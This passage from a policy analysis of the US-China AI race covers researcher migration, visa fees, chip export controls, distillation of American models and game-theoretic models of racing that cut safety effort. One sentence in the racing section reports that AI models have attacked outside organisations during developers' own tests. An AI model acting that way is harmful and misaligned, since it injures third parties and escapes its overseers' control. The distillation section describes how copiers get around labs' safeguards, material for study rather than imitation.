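The few who left are disproportionately important. Two founded companies, two took leading roles at technology giants and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and started Moonshot AI. Many American start-ups now use its open-weight Kimi models.

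More recent figures look worse for the United States. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, the share who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. This is compatible with Sheehan and Zhuang's finding, because the newer figures include people who studied in any foreign country and people who graduated after 2019. Together, the two results suggest that most established researchers stay, while younger ones are more willing to return.

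The larger change is in arrivals, which have fallen 89% since 2017 by Stanford HAI's count. More researchers still arrive than leave, according to Fortune (2026), so the American pool is probably still growing, but much more slowly.

### DeepSeek's authors

DeepSeek is the usual example of a Chinese laboratory that didn't need American training. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, to trace the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 had only been at Chinese institutions. Forty-nine had been at an American one, 31 of them for just a year.

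The Hoover Institution's update of June 2026 adds two papers. Now 145 of 271 authors with known affiliations (53.5%) have spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, a slightly smaller share than before. Eighty have had an American affiliation, and most of them are back in China.

The authors counted in these numbers include business staff and people who label data, as well as researchers. Some of the matches are also doubtful. The first study places DeepSeek authors at a children's hospital in Boston and at a drug company, and the catalogue may have mixed up people with the same name. Only ten of the 31 people who worked on every paper are in the all-Chinese group, so the core team has more foreign experience than the rest.

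Data on DeepSeek's researchers can't support the Hoover Institution's conclusion that the United States has a retention problem because it trains researchers who then leave. A sample drawn from a Chinese company's staff includes people who left for China but omits those who stayed in the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang measured retention the right way, by starting with people in the United States and following them over time. The DeepSeek studies are much better evidence that China can train frontier researchers at home. American visa rules could not have retained the 145 DeepSeek researchers who never came to the United States, though more welcoming rules might have attracted a few of them.

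### What American rules do to a researcher's choice

The H-1B is the main American visa for skilled workers. An employer must sponsor the applicant, and most companies have to enter an annual lottery for a limited number of places. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 payment for many new H-1B workers. Earlier fees were between $2,000 and $5,000, according to Financial Express' *Huge relief for Indian H-1B workers*. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump’s $100,000 H-1B fee blocked again*, the charge mainly affected people hired from abroad and largely spared foreign students who switched visas inside the country.

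Employers did not have to pay the $100,000 H-1B fee as of 4 December, according to Garfinkel Immigration Law Firm's *FY 2028 H-1B Cap Season* (2026). A federal judge in Boston called it an unlawful tax in June 2026, and on 30 September a judge in California blocked agencies from enforcing it because they had skipped the required public consultation. The government is appealing both rulings, as Financial Express' *$100K H-1B visa fee battle escalates as Trump administration fights court rejection* (2026) reports, and Trump has extended the order imposing the fee to September 2027. The fee may still deter employers because the government intends to collect the money if it wins, as National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026) warns.

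A separate fee that the Department of Homeland Security proposed in August could do more damage. Employers would pay $103,265 for every H-1B petition that counts towards the annual limit, including those for people with American advanced degrees, so companies would pay for the foreign graduates who were mostly exempt from the first fee. Universities would largely avoid the new fee because their hires don't count towards the limit. Start-ups often can't afford $100,000 to hire a researcher, though big AI companies can if they badly want the person.

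The visa lottery now gives the best-paid jobs four entries and the lowest-paid jobs one, which favours experienced engineers over new graduates and probably helps AI companies. But the Labor Department has suspended Microsoft and seven other companies from a certification programme that leads to permanent residence. This affects people who already live in the United States and want to stay.

Many AI researchers first arrive as students, so they choose a country earlier in their careers. In 2024, 61% of people who received American computer science doctorates had a first degree from abroad. A rule published in July 2026 would have admitted foreign students for at most four years at a time, less than most doctorates take. A court struck it down on 16 November, according to National Law Review's *Court Vacates DHS Rule Setting Fixed Admission Periods* (2026).

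Research budgets affect the same students, because professors usually pay doctoral students out of grants. The White House asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's 2026 budget by more than half. Congress kept most of the money, but agencies had already cancelled many grants. Courts and Congress have stopped much of what would have driven researchers away, but a student choosing where to spend the next five years can't be sure they will keep doing so.

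### What other countries offer

China's K visa, introduced in October 2025, lets young foreign science and technology graduates enter without a sponsoring employer. It's simpler than the H-1B for someone who has no job yet, but it doesn't help attract Chinese citizens abroad, who are much more likely than foreigners to move to China and don't need a visa. China recruits researchers trained overseas through programmes such as the Qiming Plan, which offers salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing.

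An American AI company could outbid that salary. Returning researchers told The Economist that a strong job market, interesting work and being near family outweighed long hours and fierce competition. A government has little influence over where researchers' families live, but China has helped create the jobs. Ten years ago, a researcher who wanted to work at the frontier had few options in China.

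In its November 2025 budget, Canada promised a faster route for H-1B holders and C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers, partly through new research chairs. A chair gives a professor a secure post and money for a team, which is attractive when American grants are uncertain. But Canada lost more AI talent than it gained in 2025, as did Germany and, on a larger scale, India, according to AI Index figures in ThePrint.

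The European Union has set aside €500 million for 2025 to 2027 to attract scientists in all fields. Britain's £54 million Global Talent Fund aims to bring in about 60 to 80 researchers, including members of their teams. Such funds can build a good university group but are too small to staff a frontier laboratory, and researchers who need thousands of chips will still consider where they can get them. Recruitment will therefore probably work best in countries that also offer compute or companies worth joining.

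### Vetting and recruitment

American laboratories depend on researchers from China while needing to keep their secrets from China. As many NeurIPS authors at American institutions earned their first degree in China as in the United States. According to a leaked staff list, half of the staff at Meta's superintelligence laboratory were from China.

Vetting can mean checking a visa applicant, investigating a new employee or limiting who can access a model's weights. Each makes theft harder, and the threat is serious enough that senators have questioned Nvidia's chief executive about a suspected spy. But the checks also affect honest people. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt that the American government had racially profiled them. Many of the prosecutions that frightened them later collapsed. Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate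 students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document its researchers' ties to China.

No study separates the effect of vetting from the effects of visa delays, the pandemic and better jobs in China. The high stay rate suggests that suspicion alone rarely drives out established researchers. Suspicion probably matters more to young researchers with good offers from Chinese universities such as Tsinghua.

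Excluding people by nationality is also a poor way to protect know-how. Dismissed researchers take what they have learned to their next employer, which may be in China. Strict limits on all staff's access to model weights would protect a laboratory's most valuable files while losing fewer recruits. They wouldn't stop someone from passing on an idea, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues accept some leakage to superpowers. A government that thinks a single stolen method could decide the race will find that leakage unacceptable, and will have to recruit from a smaller pool of researchers.

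### If AI does more of the research

Automation could change how valuable all these people are. If AI systems take over routine coding and experiments, laboratories may need fewer junior researchers and care more about how many chips they have. The few people who choose what to investigate could become more valuable, since each would direct many AI agents. They would become less valuable if AI systems also learned to choose research questions well.

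Nobody knows how far or how fast the automation of research will go, which favours policies that work quickly. An experienced researcher who gets a visa this year can contribute this year, whereas a new doctoral student will finish in about 2032. Cutting doctoral places on the assumption that machines will replace the graduates would still be risky, because if automation stalls, a country will need at least five years to train the missing researchers.

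## How secure a lead is: export controls, fast following and the cost of slowing down

People who want the United States to race and people who want it to slow down both base their plans on its lead over China. The first group thinks the lead is too small to risk, while the second wants to give up part of it to improve safety.

The size of the American lead depends on the measure. In the spring Stanford HAI called the gap in model performance "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7%, Business Today (2026) reports. By late November the gap looked wide again. On the research firm Artificial Analysis's index, which combines many tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. American companies had released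 stronger models since the spring, but Artificial Analysis had also added tests on which Chinese models do badly. The 2.7% lead and the 18-point lead are on different scales, so we can't use them to measure how much the gap grew.

The measured gap between US and Chinese models also depends on the task. Bloomberg Intelligence put the overall gap at 6% in June, its lowest ever. But Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, scored 13 on long coding tasks, against 26 for Claude Opus 4.8. On shorter command-line tasks, it scored 81 against 85.

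The American lead is easier to interpret in months than in percentages. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute puts the best Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

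These figures probably understate the lead. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Havard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher, found Chinese models four to six months behind on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. He thinks Chinese developers may be training their models to do well on the public tests, possibly without meaning to. Most estimates also count from public release. ChinaTalk adds about two months because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for a while, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Both corrections lengthen the estimated lead, so it is probably closer to nine months than to four.

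The think tank IAPS expects a Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos by February 2027, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. That would be about ten months after Mythos alarmed Washington in April 2026.

The gap in compute is far larger. ChinaTalk uses an Institute for Progress estimate that the top American developers have roughly 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. This produces a lead of only months because each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last, and because Chinese developers learn from American models.

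### Two arguments about selling chips

Export controls are supposed to preserve the compute gap. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) says they make AI development harder but don't prevent it, and that they affect a whole industry more than a single training run. A Chinese company can usually gather enough chips to train one good model, but then has fewer left for experiments and serving customers.

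Opponents of selling chips to China argue that every sale shortens America's lead. The Institute for Progress estimates that having 16 times China's compute should by itself give America a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each time China doubled its compute relative to America's, the lead would shrink by a little over three months. Sales to China would also leave fewer chips for American customers. Amazon doesn't expect to have enough computing power to meet demand this year or next, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

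Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that limited chip sales to China keep Chinese developers on American technology, while a total ban would speed up the development of Chinese processors. Supporters of sales add that the revenue pays for American research, but this argument is weak during a shortage, because Nvidia can sell the same chips elsewhere.

Huang's point about dependence is better. DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's equivalent, which is what he warned about. But the Chinese government wants its companies to make that move whether or not American chips are on sale. Reuters' *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the government told data centres with any state funding to use only domestic chips. Those less than 30% complete had to remove foreign ones. Selling American chips might keep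 private Chinese companies dependent, but it is unlikely to change the state's plans.

### The rules since 2022, and the ways around them

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then sold China weaker chips that the rules allowed, such as the H20. These chips run trained models well, which also makes them useful for training models to reason. According to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, H20s kept reaching China until the spring of 2025 because officials took months to act on warnings. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader licensing scheme that was never enforced.

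In November 2025 the White House told other agencies that it wouldn't let Nvidia sell the B30A to China. The B30A is a scaled-down version of a newer chip, but it is still useful for training when a company links many together. Two months later the White House approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying them, to protect its own chip industry. Congress has since learned that Nvidia consulted Alibaba and ByteDance about the proposed licence terms for the H200, according to Seattle Chinese Times' *Nvidia Faces Intensified Congressional Scrutiny Over AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). It is unclear whether their advice changed the terms.

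Chinese companies have found other sources of chips. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, normally used for gaming and design, that fall just under the limits. Some chips arrive illegally. One network put a made-up brand on Nvidia chips and moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth. According to Fortune (2025), the think tank CSIS alleges that Huawei used shell companies to get more than 2 million AI chip dies (the silicon inside a processor) from TSMC. But enforcement can work. After the US threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

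Until last month Chinese companies could rent the chips they weren't allowed to buy. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, reports that the Institute for Progress thinks such remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

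The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) describes a rule the Commerce Department issued against this on 16 November. Suppliers need a licence to send chips to any data centre in the world that will give companies from China and other restricted countries access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get one. Most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products. It adds up capacity only across linked data centres, so a Chinese company could still rent small clusters in several unconnected places and use them to serve users, though training a large model on them would be awkward.

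Export controls may already be having an effect. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Zhipu has delayed releases because it has less access to chips, and that data centres in the region now have spare capacity.

### What the Nvidia inquiry has established

The rule came four days after Huang resigned from Nvidia over his relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November. He testified in private to two House committees on 1 December and in public to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December.

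The Commerce and Justice departments said in a joint statement that Commerce opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company a month later (ETV Bharat, *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Commerce was late to act. Trump has suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China.

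It is less clear what Huang has conceded. Representative Gregory Meeks said after the private session that Huang now accepts that chips reached China illegally. Novosti Mira's *Контрабанда чипів Nvidia до Китаю* reports this as an admission about Nvidia's own chips, but Profile's *Дженсен Хуанг признал, что американские ИИ-чипы контрабандой поставляли в Китай* (2026) reports that, according to Meeks, Huang didn't say outright that he knew Nvidia's chips were among them. In his Senate statement, Huang said that he hadn't believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that he wanted to "get to the bottom of this". Lawmakers say Nvidia's general counsel contradicted parts of Huang's private testimony, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang vows to ‘get to the bottom’ of chip diversion*.

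The most serious claims remain allegations. Megaspeed denies diverting chips. Secretary of State Marco Rubio suggested in a classified memo that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited Alice Huang, but intelligence agencies haven't found direct evidence that she passed on information, according to HeadTopics' *US Lawmakers Question Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Over China Chip Ties* (2026). The attorney general said in November that the Justice Department had not determined whether she was a spy. Jensen Huang says he never gave her confidential information, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). Prosecutors have subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, not a target.

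No one has shown how many chips Megaspeed sent to China, if it sent any, so the inquiry is not yet a reason to revise estimates of China's compute. Much of what Megaspeed did openly was the kind of renting that American rules allowed until November.

### How fast following works

Fast following means catching up cheaply by learning from the leader. ChinaTalk calls it "drafting", after the way cyclists ride behind one another to face less wind.

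The best-known method of fast following is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to many questions. CNAS (2026) points out that this is often legitimate, since companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is over companies that distill a rival's model without permission.

Distillation saves so much because a follower can copy a model's successful answers without spending compute on the failed attempts. Developers now train their best models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task repeatedly and learns from the attempts that succeed. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American companies spend more than half of their compute on techniques like this, up from a twentieth in early 2024. In one experiment, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics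 test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it was trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest model.

Anthropic says five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants Congress to outlaw the practice, so it has a reason to report a large number. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found independent evidence that distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, is widespread (The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). Many of the documents concerned small, cheap models for industry, which don't threaten the American lead.

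Followers have other ways to catch up. They can use efficiency tricks that American developers have already proven, or wait a few months and buy the same training tasks and datasets for much less. They read research blogs and hear ideas from people in the industry. Spies can steal methods or model weights.

To limit distillation, Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90–99%, at a possible cost of 5–7% of its revenue. But it expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign servers, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. A developer can also train a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary.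 Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that companies have to weigh preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use.

Coding ability is especially hard to protect from copying. When Claude edits a file or runs a test on a customer's computer, the customer sees each action even if the reasoning is hidden. Chinese companies can copy the actions and check the code by running it. ChinaTalk thinks they have copied more in coding than in any other area. AI that codes well can also help to build its successor.

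### What slowing down would cost

In December 2026, ChinaTalk analyzed what would happen to Chinese AI if American developers slowed down. It estimated that China was six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American developers.

The estimate adds China's actual lag, about seven months on Epoch AI's average, to the time China gains by copying. For the second figure, the Institute for Progress starts from the 13-month lead that the difference in compute should produce, then uses evidence such as DeepSeek's own distillation experiments to estimate that unauthorised distillation recovers about 6.5 months of it. The sum is between 13 and 14 months, close to the lead expected from compute, so the two figures are consistent. ChinaTalk suspects that following gains China somewhat more than 6.5 months in total, because distillation is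 only one way to follow.

ChinaTalk then considers two kinds of slowdown. In the first, the government limits what developers can put into a model, for example by capping their compute or their use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose a good part of its lead this way, but probably not all of it. In the second, developers keep building at full speed but hold finished models back longer for testing. According to ChinaTalk, this would probably preserve the true lead and might even widen it.

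The compute figures allow a rough check on the limits. If four doublings of compute produce a 13-month gap, each halving of American compute narrows it by 3.25 months. The table assumes that China's compute stays the same, and shows the lead that remains if copying always closes 6.5 months of the gap or if it always closes half of it.

| American compute for frontier work | Ratio to China's | Lead without copying | Lead if copying wins back 6.5 months | Lead if copying wins back half |
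|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 to 1 | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | none | 3.25 months |
| An eighth | 2 to 1 | 3.25 months | none | 1.6 months |

The last column is more favourable because China also slows down when it has less to copy. The truth is probably between the two columns, so the United States could halve its compute and stay ahead, as ChinaTalk expects.

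But halving compute would also delay American developers by only about three months, far short of the year or two that Amodei wants. By the same arithmetic, delaying them by a year would mean cutting American compute to about a thirteenth, barely more than China's.

Stricter chip controls could restore some of the lead. If rented compute is a quarter of China's total and the November rule removed all of it, the lead would grow by about 1.3 months. American chips of every kind will provide about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, according to 80,000 Hours. Cutting off all of these chips would add about five months, although no government could fully achieve that.

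Delaying releases works differently because it delays copying. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and a Chinese company matches it in October, seven months after the release and nine months after the model was finished. If the American company instead waits until September to release the model, the Chinese company starts copying six months later than in the first case and matches it the following April. Users still see a gap of seven months, but the true lead, measured from when the model was finished, has grown from nine months to 15.

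This works only up to a point, because the Chinese company would have got there without copying by about the middle of that April. Waiting beyond September therefore wouldn't hold it back any further, and each extra month would shorten the lead that users see. The estimate also depends on nothing leaking before release, and stolen weights or borrowed ideas could help China sooner. As ChinaTalk acknowledges, a delay doesn't slow capabilities, because the developer can use the unreleased model to build the next one.

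American developers would lose revenue in either case. ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese rivals, which are still small. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

Ordinary safety rules would shorten the lead much less than either scenario. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists what the main proposals ask of large developers, such as publishing a safety policy, protecting whistleblowers and testing whether a model could help cause mass casualties. These requirements seem unlikely to shorten the lead by even a month.

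### Reasons to doubt the estimates

All of these numbers are uncertain. ChinaTalk says that evidence on distillation is scarce and that other estimates vary a lot. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examines what three Chinese companies used Claude for and finds the likely effect "very mixed". Much distillation just cleans up existing data, which many models can do. Interconnected adds that only some Chinese developers distil American models.

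The lead also depends on the ratio of compute. At nine to one, the figure Parrack uses for the two countries as a whole, the same method would give a lead of about ten months without copying. Copying would then shorten the lead by only about three months, and the United States would start to lose its public lead much sooner if it delayed releases.

China might also shift from following to inventing. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he told staff that copying Claude could close the gap but was unlikely to put them ahead. If American companies succeed in blocking distillation, they may push other developers to the same conclusion. ChinaTalk counters that there is little reason to expect developers with less compute to innovate more, since they can run fewer experiments.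 That is right for the next year or two, but after that it depends on whether China stays short of chips. The AI Futures Project expects the United States to win a race in the next few years, but thinks China would be in a strong position if the decisive advances came in the 2030s.

Having the best models also doesn't guarantee that a country leads in their use. Chinese open-weight models are the base for about 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, costs less than a tenth as much to run as Anthropic's Fable 5. If economic and military strength comes mainly from using good models widely, a lead of a few months may matter less than either racers or pacers assume, and a country would lose less by slowing down.

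Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that better estimates of the lead would settle the policy. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Without a number agreed in advance, any lead can seem too small to justify slowing down. Many of the people Qian asked pointed to China's strengths in areas other than AI models, but Qian thinks most of these matter little in the short run. For instance, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace missing chips.

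### Data that would narrow the range

The new limits on renting compute and on distillation should help show how much Chinese developers depend on them. If they depend on both as much as the Institute for Progress thinks, China's lag on private tests should grow over the next year from the current eight to ten months towards a year or more. Tom's Hardware already expects the gap that users see to widen to about nine months. If the lag stays the same, either Chinese developers relied on renting and distillation less than these estimates imply, or they have found ways around the limits.

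Because the two limits arrived almost together, analysts will need to separate their effects, and one way is to compare companies. ByteDance doesn't distil outside models, so the new safeguards should barely affect it, but it does rent chips abroad. If it keeps pace while companies accused of distilling fall behind, distillation was probably the bigger help. Analysts could also compare models' skills in mathematics and coding. Hiding a model's reasoning protects its mathematical skill from distillation better than its coding skill, so losing distillation should hurt Chinese models more in mathematics, whereas a chip shortage should hurt both.

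American developers could improve every estimate of the lag by telling an independent body when they finish each model, not just when they release it. To measure the lead in use, governments would need to know how much work companies in each country do with AI, and with whose models. Adoption surveys don't provide this, because they count a firm that tried a chatbot once the same as one that runs its factory on AI.

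## Why competition might cut safety effort: the models

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines competitive pressure as how much one more unit of effort raises a competitor's chance of winning, if its rivals' effort stays the same. Pressure is weak in a lottery, where effort makes no difference, and when one competitor is so far ahead or behind that trying harder would barely change the result. It is strongest when rivals are evenly matched. A company under strong pressure moves resources into winning and away from everything else, including safety.

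Dafoe uses "safety" to mean only the precautions that a competitor doesn't already need to win. A company whose customers reject unreliable products will work on reliability however hard it competes. Competition threatens the precautions that protect the world but don't help the company sell its products.

A developer might cut safety precautions even if it alone faced the danger, because the prize could be worth the risk. It will cut more if its speed also endangers others, because it ignores the danger to them. This ignored danger is called the hazard externality.

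### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race that researchers still build on. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works without a disaster.

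Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. The runner-up compares two options:

- It can overtake the leader by setting its safety just over D below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, the runner-up then wins with a safety level of about s − D, which is also what winning is worth to it.
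- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up.

The runner-up therefore cuts its safety and overtakes if s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. To stay in front, the leader has to keep its safety at or below D/e, or at 1 if D/e is greater than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can set its safety level no higher than 0.2 without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. At that level, the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the limit rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. The runner-up could then win with a safety level of 0.2, which is worth 0.2 to it, but letting the leader win is also worth 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5), so it gains nothing by overtaking. The limit is the lead divided by enmity (D/e), and the leader has to go below it if it expects its rival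 to take even bigger risks.

The formula covers both of the main proposals for slowing down. Pacing from a lead is meant to increase the lead, D, and joint restraint is meant to reduce enmity, e. But a policy can change both D and e. If export controls doubled the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 and the resulting hostility raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety would stay at 0.4.

### How many competitors there are

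Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous because it narrows the expected gap between the top two. The table gives the chance of disaster under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, for teams whose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
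| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

As an exception, extra teams reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking for winning. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner among many teams is rarely weak.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that a firm can expect to gain from building artificial general intelligence (AGI) when the number of firms is below a critical level, but that above this level firms keep racing even though building AGI has a negative expected value for them.

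A made-up example shows why a firm would do this. Suppose winning is worth 100, a disaster costs every firm 50 whether or not it takes part, and a disaster is 70% likely. Even a firm certain to win would expect 30 − 35, a loss of 5. With five equal firms, each has a one-in-five chance of the prize and expects 6 − 35, a loss of 29. A firm that drops out while the other four continue expects a loss of 35, so it stays in, even though all five would be better off if nobody raced.

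Dziuda uses this to explain why the heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where both work, her co-author Bueno de Mesquita adds that these companies may sincerely want regulation, since a rule that applied to all of them would relieve the pressure on each. A rule could also protect large companies from newcomers, so an executive's support for it doesn't show which motive is stronger.

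*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which players deploy as if there were no risk of disaster, however large that risk is. This happens when coming first brings a large advantage and the disaster would hit all players anyway.

### What rivals can see

In the table, the teams are safest when they know nothing about where they stand in the race. A team that learns it is close behind has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that learns its rival is close has to respond. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard.

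Models in which companies can observe and respond to each other over time mostly support openness. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can each permanently stop development. Stopping ends the danger from further development, and the firm keeps earning from what it has already built. If the danger is small compared with the profit from advancing, each firm continues whatever its rival does. If the danger is large, each firm wants to stop, but only if the other stops too.

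Racing until disaster strikes can be stable if firms are slow to find out that a rival has stopped, because a firm that stops loses ground before anyone responds. It is not stable if they find out quickly, although each firm would still prefer to stop second.

If trust is so low that each firm thinks its rival may be the type that never stops, both race until disaster. At middling levels of trust, better detection can at first make things worse, because a firm may be tempted to wait for proof that its rival has stopped instead of stopping unconditionally.

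*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which firms can slow down and speed up again at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a shared danger appears once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of that knowledge. Firms race when the danger is low, only pacing is stable when it is high, and either can happen in between.

Suppose profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race, and safety advances at half the top speed of development. If both firms slow down to match safety, their profits grow by only 5% a year. Together, they are better off slowing down if racing carries a constant hazard of disaster above 5% a year. The hazard must be higher before an individual firm would choose to slow down, because racing alone also takes business from its rival.

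Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new models. The longer a firm can hide one, the larger the lead it can build before its rival reacts, and the more it gains by cheating. This is a drawback of slowing down by withholding finished models from release, which otherwise looks like the least demanding way for the United States to protect its lead over China. Fudenberg and Koh probably understate the problem, because in their model a system poses no danger until the firm deploys it, whereas AI models have already attacked outside organisations during companies' own tests.

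The 2013 and 2026 models disagree because they consider different kinds of information. Learning how close a rival is encourages a developer to take more risks, but stopping becomes safer once the developer learns that its rival has stopped. The evaluators Amodei wants inside each company could in principle confirm a slowdown without telling competitors how capable the latest AI model is.

### Subsidies and the safety tax

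When a government makes compute cheaper for its developers, they may spend the savings on safety or on speed. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models when each is more likely. The model includes a "safety tax", the extra cost of deploying a system aligned with human values instead of an equally capable one that isn't.

Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Performance, p, grows with the compute used for it, raised to a power β. Safety, s, grows with the compute used for safety, raised to a power α, divided by p raised to a power θ. When θ is high, making a system more capable makes it much harder to keep safe. The developer with the better performance is more likely to win the contest, and s is the odds that its system causes no disaster.

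Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer gets four times as much compute and splits it between safety and performance in the same proportions as before. Its performance doubles, and its safety would also double if performance were unchanged. If θ is 0, the odds of avoiding a disaster double. If θ is 1, the two effects cancel and the odds stay the same. If θ is 2, the odds halve, for example from 4 to 1 down to 2 to 1, which raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 33%.

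Jensen and colleagues find the same threshold when identical developers choose their own spending. Cheaper compute reduces safety if θ is greater than α/β, and increases it if θ is smaller. A general subsidy for data centres or chips therefore raises or lowers safety depending on a number that nobody has measured for frontier models.

Who gets the subsidy also matters. In this model, a large enough subsidy to a single developer always produces a safe outcome, because its competitors can no longer keep up and it can spend its cheap compute on precautions. A smaller subsidy to the same developer can make the outcome less safe. The large-subsidy result assumes that the size of the prize is fixed. A developer that earns more from every improvement would spend some of the cheap compute on going faster, even without a rival.

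If the government can't afford to end the contest, it has to choose among competitors. Jensen and colleagues compare what happens when one developer pays half the price its competitor pays:

- **A more productive developer.** With a steep safety tax, helping the stronger developer is better than helping the weaker one, because a wider gap takes pressure off the leader. If the tax is steep enough, helping neither is better still. With a low safety tax, it can be better to help the weaker developer, since a large gap would push it to cut corners.
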